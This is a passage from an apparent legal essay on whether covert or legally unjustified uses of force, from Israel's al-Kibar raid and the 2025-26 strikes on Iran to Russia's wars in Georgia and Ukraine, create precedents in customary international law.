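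North Korea was the only state that condemned the attack at the time. No Arab government commented, and nobody brought the matter before the Security Council for debate. States stayed quiet even after 24 April 2008, when the CIA released a video and a briefing on the reactor. The Council discussed weapons proliferation the next day, and according to the official summary nobody mentioned the raid or the reactor. At a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that began a few days later, even Syria's official statement did not mention the attack. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Mohamed ElBaradei, objected that Israel had used force before his inspectors could establish the facts, but he did not directly deny Israel's right to do so.

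Israel's silence is only one possible explanation for the difference from 1981. The two cases also differed in other ways, any of which could explain much of the gap. Iraq had declared Osirak and accepted inspections, while Syria had hidden a reactor of a type suited to making plutonium for weapons. Syria was isolated, and Spector and Cohen suspect that many Arab governments were not sorry to see its project fail. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian ambassador, gave a simpler reason, that the governments involved had released too little reliable information. Both Israel's and Syria's silence contributed to that.

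### Whether al-Kibar counts for anything in law

When Israel admitted the raid in March 2018, it still gave no legal justification. Chachko called the operation "a data point" on pre-emptive self-defence against nuclear threats, but accepted that the lack of a justification made it hard to argue that the raid supported any such right. Chachko wrote that it would be unwise to conclude that the states that did not protest had acquiesced. Yet their muted response might suggest that some would consider such a right in extreme circumstances, where a hostile neighbour was secretly building a military reactor.

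Kevin Jon Heller thought even this went too far. In *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence*, published on Opinio Juris, he argued that Israel's admission was politically important but had no legal implications. Israel had claimed no right, so under paragraph 207 of *Nicaragua* its conduct could not help to create one. For the same reason, other states did not need to react, since they could not be expected to guess at a legal theory and then denounce it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, had consistently rejected pre-emptive self-defence, and it could stay silent about al-Kibar without legal consequence.

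Chachko replied that the International Law Commission does not limit the duty to react to cases where a state has stated its legal position, and that an attack that damages other states' interests might call for a reaction by itself. Heller answered that if Israel had known the raid was unlawful and gone ahead anyway, the raid could even count as evidence against the right.

Heller has the stronger legal argument. Chachko is right that the commission's wording is broad, but the commission asks whether states accept a practice as lawful, and states can't accept a claim that nobody has made. Tom Ruys, who later co-edited the case studies on force with Corten and Hofer, reached much the same conclusion before Israel admitted carrying out the raid. In a passage that Heller quotes beneath Lederman's *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Ruys wrote that the uncertain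 facts, the missing justification and the lack of reaction "by and large disqualify" the raid as a precedent for customary law.

Karimi (2026), in *Armed Attack on (Military) Nuclear Programs*, also gives the silence no weight, but for a less convincing reason. Karimi, who teaches law in Iran, argues that other states did not know enough to react because Syria kept quiet for some weeks. But Syria's letter to the UN, which Karimi cites, is dated 9 September, three days after the raid. Governments knew early on that Israel had attacked something. They had no official account of the target until the following April, but after that ignorance is a much weaker excuse.

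States were also less silent about the raid than either side in this debate assumed. A commenter on Heller's post pointed out that the Non-Aligned Movement had condemned it at its 2012 summit as "a flagrant violation of the UN Charter". The protest came nearly five years after the raid, but it still counts because the commission asks whether states failed to react over time. It slightly weakens Heller's claim that no reaction was needed, since these governments evidently thought one worth making. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that they had come to accept such attacks.

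Lederman, a former US Justice Department lawyer, had asked more broadly whether covert action can shape custom at all. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, answered that making custom is a public process, so a practice that no state publicly justifies has no legal weight even if everybody knows about it. By that standard, drone strikes that a government refuses to confirm, or secret sabotage of a rival's AI project, would not change the law. Milanovic added that later events could lead people to reinterpret al-Kibar. Israel had not publicly given its reasons for the strike, but Craig Martin noted in the same discussion that advocates of preventive self-defence were already citing the lack of condemnation as a sign that their view was gaining ground.

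### Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. This time both states wrote to the Security Council. According to Karimi, Israel's letter called its operation a "last resort" and called Iran's nuclear and missile programmes a threat thirteen times. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) invoked the collective self-defence of Israel and stated that the US strikes aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon.

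The Americans based their case on both the nuclear danger and attacks by Iran and its allied militias over more than four decades, including the hundreds of ballistic missiles launched at Israel in 2024. They described Israel's campaign as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. Karimi reads both letters as showing a belief that states may use force against a potential nuclear weapons programme. That is a fair reading of the stated aim, but a government could accept the American argument because of the earlier attacks and still reject preventive strikes.

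The Council met three times without reaching agreement. According to Karimi, Russia, China, Algeria, Pakistan, Iraq, Guyana and Kuwait called the attacks inconsistent with international law. Britain, France, Denmark, Greece, Panama and Somalia either referred to Israel's right of self-defence or made the very different point that Iran's nuclear programme was dangerous. After the American strikes, Britain told the Council that Iran's programme was a serious threat, that the United States had acted to alleviate it, and that British forces had not taken part, but it did not call the strikes lawful.

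The lack of a resolution in 2025 is weak evidence that the law has changed. The United States was willing to condemn the attacker in 1981, but in 2025 it was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution. States' speeches are better evidence, and they suggest that opposition to such attacks has weakened since Osirak. Karimi concludes that states no longer consistently reject these attacks, but that they remain too divided for a new exception to have emerged. The first conclusion is more credible because Karimi, an Iranian scholar, had little reason to concede it.

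Karimi's best evidence for an emerging exception is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because at least 37 states joined the United States in it. The former drafter writing in Just Security objects that Washington based its legal case on the claim that Iraq had materially breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution, not on preventive self-defence. If a state's stated reason determines what its conduct can prove, the invasion adds little to the case for an exception, however many states took part.

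### Iran from February 2026

The United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening attack. The United States reported to the Council ten days later. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz again claimed individual self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel. He said the operations would also protect American forces and keep shipping moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Israel invoked Article 51 in its own letter, as Meletis (2026) reported in *The attack on Iran at the UN*.

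Waltz argued that any judgment of how imminent the threat was had to consider Iran's conduct since the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. He called Iran "a uniquely dangerous actor", which limits the argument to Iran, much as NATO's governments limited theirs to Kosovo. His other main argument was that the campaign was the latest stage of an existing armed conflict, so the United States was not starting a war. That argument is far more general, because many pairs of states have fought and never fully made peace. If they could all resume fighting without a new attack to answer, the ban on force would protect very few of them.

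Just Security's former drafter thinks this argument confuses the law on how to fight with the law on when a state may fight. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 attack on Ukraine lawful. There was also no fighting to continue, because the American defence secretary had announced in June 2025 that the earlier round had ended in a ceasefire. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, nevertheless repeated the claim on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which describes the campaign as "only the latest round". This fuller explanation came almost two months into the war, a delay that Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* calls unusual by past American standards.

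In public, officials gave reasons that the lawyers had left out. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, sorts the administration's explanations into protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime and self-defence, and finds that they often conflicted. Under Azaria's test, if an acting state makes several inconsistent claims, nobody can tell which of them a silent state has accepted, so the law stays as it was. Inconsistent justifications may therefore limit a precedent about as well as no justification would. But the two letters and the April memorandum make broadly the same argument, and a lawyer looking for a precedent would cite those and ignore the speeches.

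Few governments endorsed that argument. Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that they had not taken part, but they neither approved nor condemned the attack. Canada and Australia supported American action to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, without saying it was legal, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). China's ambassador called the attack "brazen", VOV World reported. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation, according to OPB's *Here's how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026). Iran called the attack "open armed aggression" and claimed a right of self-defence, L'Orient Today reported.

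Britain and France are permanent members of the Security Council, so on Azaria's view they are among the states expected to speak. Their evasions could therefore be stronger evidence of acceptance than the silence of a small country on another continent. But Britain's actions, at least, suggest that it did not accept the war as lawful. The former drafter notes that Spain, and initially Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in what they considered an illegal war. A state that refuses to help a powerful ally takes a risk, so its refusal is better evidence of its legal view than a carefully neutral statement.

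### The American strike on Shayrat

On 4 April 2017 a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed 86 people, according to initial reports. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat airbase, from which it said the Syrian government had launched the attack. The United States acknowledged the strike but offered no international legal basis for it. In his letter to Congress, President Trump relied on his constitutional powers. Ten days after the strike, the administration had not sent the Security Council an Article 51 report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strike on Syrian Airbase* (2017).

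Trump cited a vital national security interest in stopping the spread and use of chemical weapons, and the White House spokesman said the strike had humanitarian purposes. These reasons resemble the American statements that the judges in *Nicaragua* treated as policy rather than as claims of legal right.

Other governments were less careful. Mika Hayashi surveyed their statements in *The U.S. Airstrike After the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, an analysis for the American Society of International Law. Hardly any mentioned the American security interest. Several referred to humanitarian suffering, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called the strike "understandable". But Hayashi also found governments justifying the strike as enforcement of the ban on chemical weapons, which Washington had not done. Britain supported it "because war crimes have consequences", and France and Germany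 said that such crimes could not "remain unpunished".

The United States supplied the practice, but something like the opinio juris came from the states that commented on it. Hayashi suggests that this combination might strengthen the case for a new rule, provided the United States did not later contradict what the others had said. *Nicaragua* makes that doubtful, because the Court looked first for a claim by the state that acted. Hakimi also shows that the states backing the strike had signalled that their support was specific to that case, and Hayashi found no consensus behind any of the possible justifications. Still, the United States had lost some control over how others understood its action. Its supporters had described the strike as punishment, which is an awkward defence because international law forbids armed reprisals.

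A year later, after another suspected chemical attack, the United States struck Syria again, this time with Britain and France. The American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, called the operation "justified, legitimate, and proportionate". Bellinger told Masters that these were carefully chosen, quasi-legal words, which suggested the administration's lawyers could not call the strike lawful. He compared the wording to the American position on Kosovo.

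American silence about the legal basis for the Shayrat strike kept it from becoming a clear legal precedent, though opposition to the possible justifications might have done so anyway. The strike was easier to reuse as a political example. It had shown that a limited attack in response to chemical weapons would draw wide support from allies, even without a legal argument, and two of those allies took part in the next strike. This is only modest evidence of imitation, because the same American president ordered both strikes against the same government and might have ordered the second however the world had received the first.

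The United States also could not keep its partners from stating a legal basis. In 2018 Britain published a legal position that defended the joint operation as humanitarian intervention, a right the United States does not accept, and set out conditions for using force on that basis. Eight years later, D'Alessandra used the British statement as the example of a government claiming that right when asking whether the law would have allowed an attack on Iran to protect its protesters.

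## Russia's claims in the 2008 war in Georgia

Russia had condemned NATO's war over Kosovo. In August 2008 it sent its army into Georgia without Security Council authorization, and its officials defended the invasion partly with arguments that Western governments had used to defend their own uses of force.

### The five-day war

South Ossetia was an autonomous district of Georgia in Soviet times. Separatists fought Georgian forces there in 1991 and 1992, and in Abkhazia, a region on the Black Sea, from 1992 to 1994. Georgia lost control of large parts of both regions. Under a ceasefire signed at Sochi in 1992, Russian, Georgian and Ossetian peacekeepers patrolled South Ossetia together under a Russian commander.

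Late on 7 August 2008, after days of fighting between South Ossetian militia and Georgian forces, Georgia shelled the South Ossetian capital, Tskhinvali, and sent in at least 10,000 troops. Russian forces drove them out, then advanced into the rest of Georgia, reaching the port of Poti and stopping short of the capital, Tbilisi. Russian and Abkhaz forces also took the upper Kodori Valley, the part of Abkhazia that Georgia still held. French President Nicolas Sarkozy negotiated a ceasefire on 12 August. About 850 people had died, and well over 100,000 had fled their homes.

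In December 2008 the European Union set up a fact-finding mission (IIFFMCG) under the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini. The mission published its findings the following September in IIFFMCG's *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia* (2009), better known as the Tagliavini report. The mission was not a court and had no access to intelligence reports. Tagliavini told Tavberidze (2024) that it had worked from the information available in 2008 and early 2009. Carnegie (2015) still considered the report a useful baseline.

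### Defending the peacekeepers

Russia's main legal claim was self-defence. In its Article 51 report of 11 August (United Nations, 2008), Russia described a massive assault on its peacekeepers and citizens as an illegal use of force against Russia itself, and called its own response strictly proportionate. Georgia also claimed self-defence in the Security Council but never formally reported it. The mission took Russia's prompt report as a sign that Russia believed its own claim.

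A state cannot plead self-defence against another state's lawful self-defence, so IIFFMCG first had to judge whether the Georgian offensive was lawful. Georgia said that it was protecting villagers from South Ossetian fire and stopping a Russian invasion already under way through the Roki tunnel. The mission accepted that South Ossetian militia had attacked Georgian villages, police and peacekeepers, and that Georgian troops could lawfully fire back on the spot. But this did not justify bombarding a town with heavy artillery and rockets for much of the night. Shortly before midnight, a Georgian general, Mamuka Kurashvili, had announced that the aim was to restore constitutional order, which sounds more like reconquest than defence, though he later withdrew the statement. The mission also found signs that Russian volunteers and some Russian troops were in South Ossetia before the offensive,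 but not enough evidence of a large-scale incursion.

Russia was therefore right that the Georgian offensive was illegal. It was less clear whether Georgia had attacked the peacekeepers. Russia told the Security Council that twelve peacekeepers had died on the first day, and later told the mission that the first casualties were two dead and five wounded. Georgia said its troops had shot back after coming under fire from the peacekeepers' compound. The mission could not confirm either account. It concluded that if Georgia had attacked the base, Russia was entitled to defend it. The peacekeepers answered to a Russian commander, so an attack on them would count as an attack on Russia.

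This claim only slightly resembles Western ones. The mission compared it with the American strikes on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s, which the United States defended as a response to attacks on ships in the Gulf. The International Court of Justice rejected that defence, partly because it was not satisfied that Iran had specifically targeted the United States. The mission thought an attack on the peacekeepers' base, by contrast, would have been aimed at Russia.

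Even so, the claim covered only the opening phase of the war, because a state defending a base may do only what is needed to remove the threat to it. Russia had bombed the Kodori Valley, sent warships to the Georgian coast and set up positions in and around major towns. The mission found that none of this was "even remotely commensurate with the threat to Russian peacekeepers". Russia replied that it had expected Georgia to attack Abkhazia next. At the Security Council, according to the United Nations summary, its ambassador said that the ships were there to create a security zone, not to blockade Georgia. The mission answered that by 9 August Georgian troops were already retreating and could not have attacked Abkhazia. Once Russian forces went beyond lawful defence, Georgia was acting in self-defence.

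Russia might have justified a larger operation if it had the right to defend South Ossetia as a whole, and Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that Russia had helped South Ossetia repel aggression. The mission thought that South Ossetia could lawfully resist the Georgian offensive, but that a territory trying to secede could not lawfully bring in a foreign army. It acknowledged that some scholars would allow both sides to seek outside help once each held separate territory. It rejected their view partly because such a rule would encourage escalation and abuse, which is as much a policy argument as a legal one. Even under the scholars' view, Russia could not lawfully have advanced beyond South Ossetia.

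### Protecting citizens with new passports

On 8 August President Dmitry Medvedev said the constitution obliged him to protect Russian citizens "wherever they may be". Lavrov later told the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly that protecting citizens in South Ossetia was a ground for self-defence.

Western governments had made similar arguments. Britain claimed to be rescuing its citizens during the Suez crisis of 1956, and the United States said it was protecting Americans when it invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. *Kosovo, South Ossetia, and Crimea*, by the international lawyer Chris Borgen in Opinio Juris, quotes Lavrov as saying in January 2009 that Russia had protected its citizens directly on its own borders, "not in the Falkland Islands". The comparison is poor, because in 1982 Britain was retaking islands it had governed until Argentina invaded them. But it reminded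 listeners that Britain had sent a fleet across the world for people it considered its own.

According to IIFFMCG, states have never accepted a separate right to use force to protect nationals abroad. They have tended to tolerate short rescue operations, such as Israel's raid on Entebbe or Germany's helicopter evacuation from Albania in 1997, but have been much more critical of larger interventions, including those in Grenada and Panama. Russia's campaign was far closer to the larger interventions. Medvedev also appealed to Russia's constitution, but a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of international law.

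Many of these citizens had only recently become Russian. At the end of 2000 Russia began to require visas from Georgians but exempted residents of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. A 2002 citizenship law let former Soviet citizens become Russian without five years' residence, a minimum income or knowledge of the language. Russia seems to have read the law as covering people who had never lived in Russia. A Russian passport made travel easier and could bring a pension. Elderly Abkhaz could reportedly draw 1,600 roubles from Russia, compared with 100 from their own authorities. In 2006 an Abkhaz official said that roughly 80 per cent of the population had Russian citizenship. Georgia had protested against the policy since at least 2003 and called it "creeping annexation".

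Russia replied that people had applied voluntarily and were entitled to citizenship under its law. The mission largely accepted the first point. But other states need to recognise a new nationality only if the person has a real connection with the country, such as family ties or long residence, and past Soviet citizenship was not enough. Georgian law had made these residents Georgians in 1993, though many probably had no practical way to refuse. The mission concluded that the vast majority were not Russian nationals under international law. It also thought it abusive for Russia to rely on a need for protection that its own policy had created.

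Russia went further than Western states had, because it gave passports to many of the people it later claimed to protect. The Americans whom the United States said were in danger in Grenada and Panama were already its citizens. If a government may hand out passports and then invade to protect the holders, it can create a reason to intervene wherever enough of its neighbours' citizens want its passport.

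### Stopping a genocide

Russian leaders also said that they were saving the Ossetians. On 8 August the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, warned the Security Council of a coming humanitarian catastrophe, according to the United Nations summary. His British counterpart had used much the same phrase to defend the bombing of Yugoslavia. Medvedev, Prime Minister Vladimir Putin and Churkin accused Georgia of genocide. Officials at first said that Georgian forces had killed about 2,000 civilians in South Ossetia, but the figure later fell to 162.

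Russian officials also invoked the responsibility to protect, a principle that governments adopted at the 2005 UN summit. It makes each state responsible for protecting its people from genocide and other mass atrocities, but outsiders still need the Security Council's authorisation to use force. Crisis Group's *Russia and the 'Responsibility to Protect'*, an op-ed from late August 2008, objected that the principle was meant to prevent another Cambodia or Rwanda and could not justify the invasion. Lavrov also blurred the principle by attributing a "responsibility to protect" to the Russian constitution and applying it to Russian citizens, whereas the UN principle covers people of any nationality.

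Russia accused Georgia of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The EU-commissioned fact-finding mission (IIFFMCG) found no evidence that Georgia had such an intent, and Russia itself made the accusation less often in later months. Georgian forces did endanger civilians by firing rockets into a populated town, which the mission considered indiscriminate. But the mission found signs of ethnic cleansing only against Georgians. South Ossetian forces and irregulars drove them from their homes and looted and destroyed their villages, and Russian troops failed to stop it.

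In its Article 51 report, Russia said its only goals were to protect its peacekeepers and citizens and to prevent further attacks on them. Its formal case did not rest on the accusation of genocide, and Russia never expressly claimed a right of humanitarian intervention. The accusation therefore did little to advance such a right in law, however useful it was in public.

### Citing an act one has condemned

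The mission also considered humanitarian intervention, because Russian leaders had implied that justification. It found that, despite the debate since Kosovo, international law still did not allow states to intervene on this ground without the Security Council's authority. Russia was also a neighbour with strategic interests in South Ossetia, and it had acted alone. Because Russia had "consistently and persistently objected" to this justification for NATO's war in Kosovo, the mission held that it was "estopped" from using the same justification in Georgia.

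It reasoned similarly about secession. Even if Kosovo's independence had started a new rule, the states that denied Kosovo's right to secede would be persistent objectors, meaning states that are not bound by a new rule because they opposed it while it was forming. They could not then claim the rule's benefits, because a state may not call something a violation and also treat it as a new rule when that suits it.

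"Estopped" may be too strong a word. In its strict form, estoppel protects a state that has relied on another's position and would be harmed by a reversal, and the mission did not show that Georgia had relied on what Russia said about Kosovo. States are also free to change their positions, and customary law could hardly develop if they were not. The outcome did not depend on this point, because on the mission's reading of the law, even a government that had approved of NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo would have had no right to invade Georgia on humanitarian grounds.

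Any government that wants to cite an act it once condemned as a legal precedent still faces this problem. It has to argue that the act was lawful, or that the law has since changed to allow such acts, and its own earlier statements are evidence against either argument. It can withdraw those statements, but then it gives up its complaint about the original act and has to accept that others may rely on the same rule, perhaps against its friends.

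Russia did not give up its legal objections over Kosovo to gain a legal precedent for the war in Georgia. In January 2009, Lavrov still called the recognition of Kosovo contrary to international law, in the same remarks in which he defended the war. Citing Kosovo as a political precedent required less consistency, because Russia could keep saying that NATO had been wrong and ask why the governments that had defended NATO were now so indignant.

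### Recognising Abkhazia and South Ossetia

On 26 August Medvedev signed decrees recognising South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent states. Russia read the decrees to the Security Council two days later, and Georgia called them illegal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Political Affairs, Peacekeeping on Georgia Developments* (2008). At the same meeting the American and Russian envoys argued sharply over Iraq and Kosovo, as Reuters' *Russia faces diplomatic isolation* (2008) reported.

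Russia had warned that it would recognise Abkhazia and South Ossetia if Western powers recognised Kosovo, which they began to do in February 2008. The day after he signed the decrees recognising the two regions, Medvedev argued in the *Financial Times* that it was impossible to tell the Abkhaz and Ossetians that what was good for the Kosovo Albanians was not good for them, because "you cannot have one rule for some and another rule for others".

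Western governments would have answered that Kosovo was unique. IIFFMCG noted that claim but reasoned more simply that a single case that had caused a major dispute among states could not amount to general practice, so Kosovo had not changed the rules on secession. When the Soviet Union broke up, its constituent republics became states within their existing borders, but smaller units inside them, such as South Ossetia and Abkhazia, did not. Russia had accepted this for years and had joined other states in affirming Georgia's territorial integrity. The mission concluded that neither region had a right to secede and that recognising them was unlawful interference in Georgia's affairs.

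Medvedev's argument also failed to persuade other governments. When the mission was writing its report, only Nicaragua had joined Russia in recognising the two regions. A complaint about double standards can embarrass the states that recognised Kosovo, but it gives the others little reason to approve of two more secessions, because if Kosovo's independence was illegal, South Ossetia's was too.

### Whether Russia wanted a rule

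Russia had reasons not to want a general right to secede or to intervene. A right that applied to South Ossetia might also have applied to Chechnya, whose own bid for independence Russia had put down by force. The mission thought that the South Ossetians' situation was not fundamentally different from that of the Chechens.

Russia had usually argued for a narrow reading of the UN Charter's exceptions to the ban on force. *Russia and the post-2014 international legal order* (Allison, 2017) argues that the dismemberment of Georgia undermined this position. Allison calls Russia's references to the responsibility to protect "abusive" and sees no wish by Russia for new rules to strengthen the principle. In Allison's account, Russia insisted on sovereignty in the wider world but treated its former Soviet neighbours as lower in a hierarchy. Allison leaves open whether Russia's later legal claims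 were a serious attempt to revise the law or simply used law to serve power.

Borgen takes the legal language more seriously. Writing soon after Russia annexed Crimea, he traced a shift in Russia's rhetoric to the war in Georgia and concluded that Russia was building a "revisionist conception of international law" for the former Soviet states, with broad rights to intervene there. A columnist in The American Conservative at first suspected that Moscow was copying Western language about Kosovo to mock it, but then acknowledged that Russia may have hoped humanitarian language would make the war more acceptable to the West.

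Mockery, or at least the exposure of a double standard, better explains Russia's accusations of genocide and its comparison with Kosovo, because Russia kept condemning what NATO had done there and claimed no general right of humanitarian intervention. Borgen's reading better fits Russia's claim that it was protecting its citizens. Russia made that claim in its formal report to the Security Council, had spent years issuing the passports that supported it, and made the argument again at the start of its intervention in Crimea. Yet it is hard to imagine Russia letting other states use the same rule, for example by handing out passports inside Russia and then sending troops to protect the people who took them.

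## Kosovo and Iraq in Russia's case for annexing Crimea and invading Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea, a region of Ukraine, in March 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. Its leaders compared both actions with Kosovo. They cited NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia when discussing the use of force without the Security Council's approval, and Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence, which most Western governments recognised, when discussing secession.

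Neither event could justify everything Russia did, because Russia needed separate arguments for the troops, the secession and the annexation. Even if a region may leave a state without that state's consent, this doesn't entitle a neighbour to send in its army. And if a government may lawfully send in its army, say to stop a massacre, that right doesn't let it keep the territory.

### Putin's speech of 18 March 2014

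Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protests. On 27 February Russian special forces without insignia seized the Crimean parliament, whose members voted behind locked doors to hold a referendum. The parliament declared independence on 11 March, and the referendum took place on 16 March. Two days later Vladimir Putin argued to Russia's legislators that Crimea should join Russia. His *Address by President of the Russian Federation* gives the fullest version of Russia's case.

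Putin denied that Russia had intervened. He said its forces "never entered Crimea" because they were already there under an agreement with Ukraine that let Russia keep a naval base at Sevastopol. He admitted sending reinforcements but said the total had stayed within the agreed limit of 25,000. But permission to keep a fleet in a port does not allow troops to seize a parliament in the host country, and the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers forces that break the terms of their stay. Putin added that he could not recall any intervention in history without a shot or a casualty, though the lack of bloodshed proves little because the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as attacks. A month later he acknowledged on television that Russian servicemen had backed the local "self-defence" units.

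Putin also said that Crimeans had chosen freely, reporting a turnout of more than 82 per cent, with over 96 per cent in favour of joining Russia. Steffen Halling, annotating the speech in dekoder's *Speech of Vladimir Putin*, replies that no independent observers could check these figures. Putin's own human rights council later estimated a turnout of 30 to 50 per cent, with 50 to 60 per cent of votes for annexation. A majority might also have chosen Russia in a fair vote, but a referendum held under Russian military control can't establish that.

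Russia also claimed that Crimea had exercised the right of nations to self-determination, just as Ukraine had when it left the Soviet Union. Christian Marxsen, an international lawyer, points out that the Soviet republics dissolved the union by agreement in December 1991, whereas Ukraine never agreed to Crimea's secession. Outside colonial situations, self-determination normally means self-government within an existing state, and Crimea was already autonomous within Ukraine.

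Putin also justified annexing Crimea by citing Kosovo, a precedent he said "our western colleagues created with their own hands in a very similar situation". He said they had agreed that Kosovo could separate from Serbia without the central authorities' permission, and that the International Court of Justice had agreed with them. He quoted two statements about declarations of independence from the Court's advisory opinion of 22 July 2010 and called them "crystal clear": that "no general prohibition may be inferred from the practice of the Security Council", and that general international law "contains no prohibition" on such declarations.

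### What the Court had been asked

Both quotations are close to the original, although the judges wrote "no applicable prohibition", but they prove much less than Putin wanted. In the International Court of Justice's *Accordance with International Law of the Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010), the judges answered a question, drafted by Serbia, about whether Kosovo's declaration was in accordance with international law. They took this to mean only whether international law prohibited it. In 1998, the Supreme Court of Canada had answered a wider question from the Canadian government about whether Quebec had a right to secede. The International Court's judges noted the difference and explained that an act that breaks no rule of international law is not necessarily the exercise of a right.

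The International Court of Justice found, by ten votes to four, that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law. States had never treated declaring independence as unlawful in itself. Some governments argued that the principle of territorial integrity implied a prohibition, but the judges held that this principle applies only between states, so it did not bind the Kosovo Albanians who signed the declaration.

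Crawford (2009), an Australian lawyer arguing for Britain, had asked the judges when and by what legal process anyone had outlawed declarations of independence. To show how little a declaration does by itself, he declared South Australia independent in the courtroom and observed that nothing had happened.

The International Court of Justice did not say that Kosovo had become a state, that other governments were right to recognise it, or that Kosovo's people had a right to leave Serbia. Some governments had argued for "remedial secession", a right to break away from a state that gravely mistreats part of its population. The judges noted sharp disagreement over whether such a right exists and whether Kosovo would qualify, and left both questions open.

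At most, then, the opinion supports the Crimean parliament, not Russia, which, as a state, must respect Ukraine's territorial integrity. Russia sent troops, recognised Crimea as independent and annexed it, and the judges had not considered whether a state may do any of these things.

### Paragraph 81

The International Court of Justice's Kosovo opinion does little to help the Crimean parliament. Several governments had reminded the judges that the Security Council had condemned earlier declarations of independence by the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia in 1965, the Turkish Cypriots in 1983 and the Bosnian Serbs in 1992. The court answered in paragraph 81 that those declarations were illegal because they "were, or would have been, connected with the unlawful use of force" or with other grave breaches of fundamental rules, not because they were unilateral. The judges added that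 the Council had never taken this view of Kosovo, and concluded that its practice showed no general prohibition on unilateral declarations of independence.

Putin quoted the International Court of Justice's conclusion, in its 2010 Kosovo opinion, that Security Council practice implies no general prohibition on declarations of independence. He left out the court's reasoning, which counts heavily against Crimea. The court said the Council had condemned the declarations in Southern Rhodesia, Northern Cyprus and Republika Srpska because they were connected with unlawful force or other grave violations of international law. Northern Cyprus is the closest of the three to Crimea. Turkish troops occupied the north of the island in 1974, and the Turkish Cypriots declared independence nine years later. Crimea's parliament declared independence twelve days after Russian troops seized its building.

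On 15 March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that would have called the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. Russia could point out that the Council never condemned Crimea's declaration of independence. But in its Kosovo opinion, the International Court of Justice had traced the illegality of earlier declarations to their connection with unlawful force, and a veto does not remove that connection.

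A better reply is that Kosovo's independence also resulted from an illegal use of force, since Serbia would probably not have lost control of the province without NATO's bombing. Marxsen, who considers the bombing illegal, answers in dekoder that almost a decade and a UN-mandated administration separated the bombing from Kosovo's declaration of independence, while Crimea's secession followed directly from Russia's use of force. The delay is a weak distinction, because the Turkish Cypriots' declaration was rejected even though it came nine years after Turkey's invasion. The UN administration is a much stronger one, because the Security Council had placed Kosovo under it with Russia's vote, whereas northern Cyprus remained under the Turkish army.

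Russia also can't rely heavily on the illegality of NATO's 1999 bombing without weakening its use of Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence as a precedent. If the bombing made that declaration unlawful, Russia can't cite it to show that Crimea's was lawful.

### How Kosovo and Crimea differed

Kosovo spent more than eight years under UN administration before it declared independence. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, led talks on its future from early 2006. In March 2007 he reported that further talks could not end the deadlock and that independence under international supervision was the only viable option. Diplomats from the European Union, the United States and Russia held another round from August to December, but it also failed. Russia annexed Crimea nineteen days after the seizure of the Crimean parliament. The Crimean authorities repeatedly brought the referendum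 forward, and nobody mediated between them and Kyiv.

No neighbour annexed Kosovo, and its constitution rules out union with any other state, including Albania, the obvious candidate. By contrast, Russia recognised Crimea as an independent state on 17 March 2014 and annexed it the next day, so independence was little more than a step in its transfer to Russia.

The record of atrocities also differs. Serbian and Yugoslav forces killed thousands of Kosovo Albanians and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. To justify annexing Crimea, Putin cited threats of repression and a bill to change Ukraine's language policy, which he admitted Kyiv had already set aside. In notes for dekoder, Halling finds no sign of attacks on Russian speakers at any point.

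Putin ridiculed this distinction. If deaths made Kosovo special, he said, "we have to make sure every conflict leads to human losses". He was right that the 2010 opinion had not relied on the death toll, and that a rule rewarding bloodshed would be perverse. But he addressed only one part of the Western case. When the American government called Kosovo unique in 2008, it also cited the breakup of Yugoslavia and the long UN administration. Legally, the atrocities matter only if a right of remedial secession exists, while an outside state's use of force matters either way.

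### Western arguments about consent

Putin's argument was stronger when he quoted the United States. In a written statement of April 2009, American lawyers had told the Court that declarations of independence "may, and often do, violate domestic legislation", but that this did not mean they violated international law. Putin said the Americans had written this, spread it all over the world and got everyone to agree, "and now they are outraged". The lawyers had also argued that the UN resolution on Kosovo gave Serbia no veto over the province's future.

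Western governments had left themselves open to the comparison with Kosovo. On 6 March 2014 President Obama objected that a referendum in Crimea would violate Ukraine's constitution as well as international law, and that any discussion of the country's future had to include its legitimate government. By the standard American lawyers had set in the Kosovo case, the constitutional objection had no bearing on international law. Western governments would have done better to rely only on their objection to Russian troops, which did have a bearing on it.

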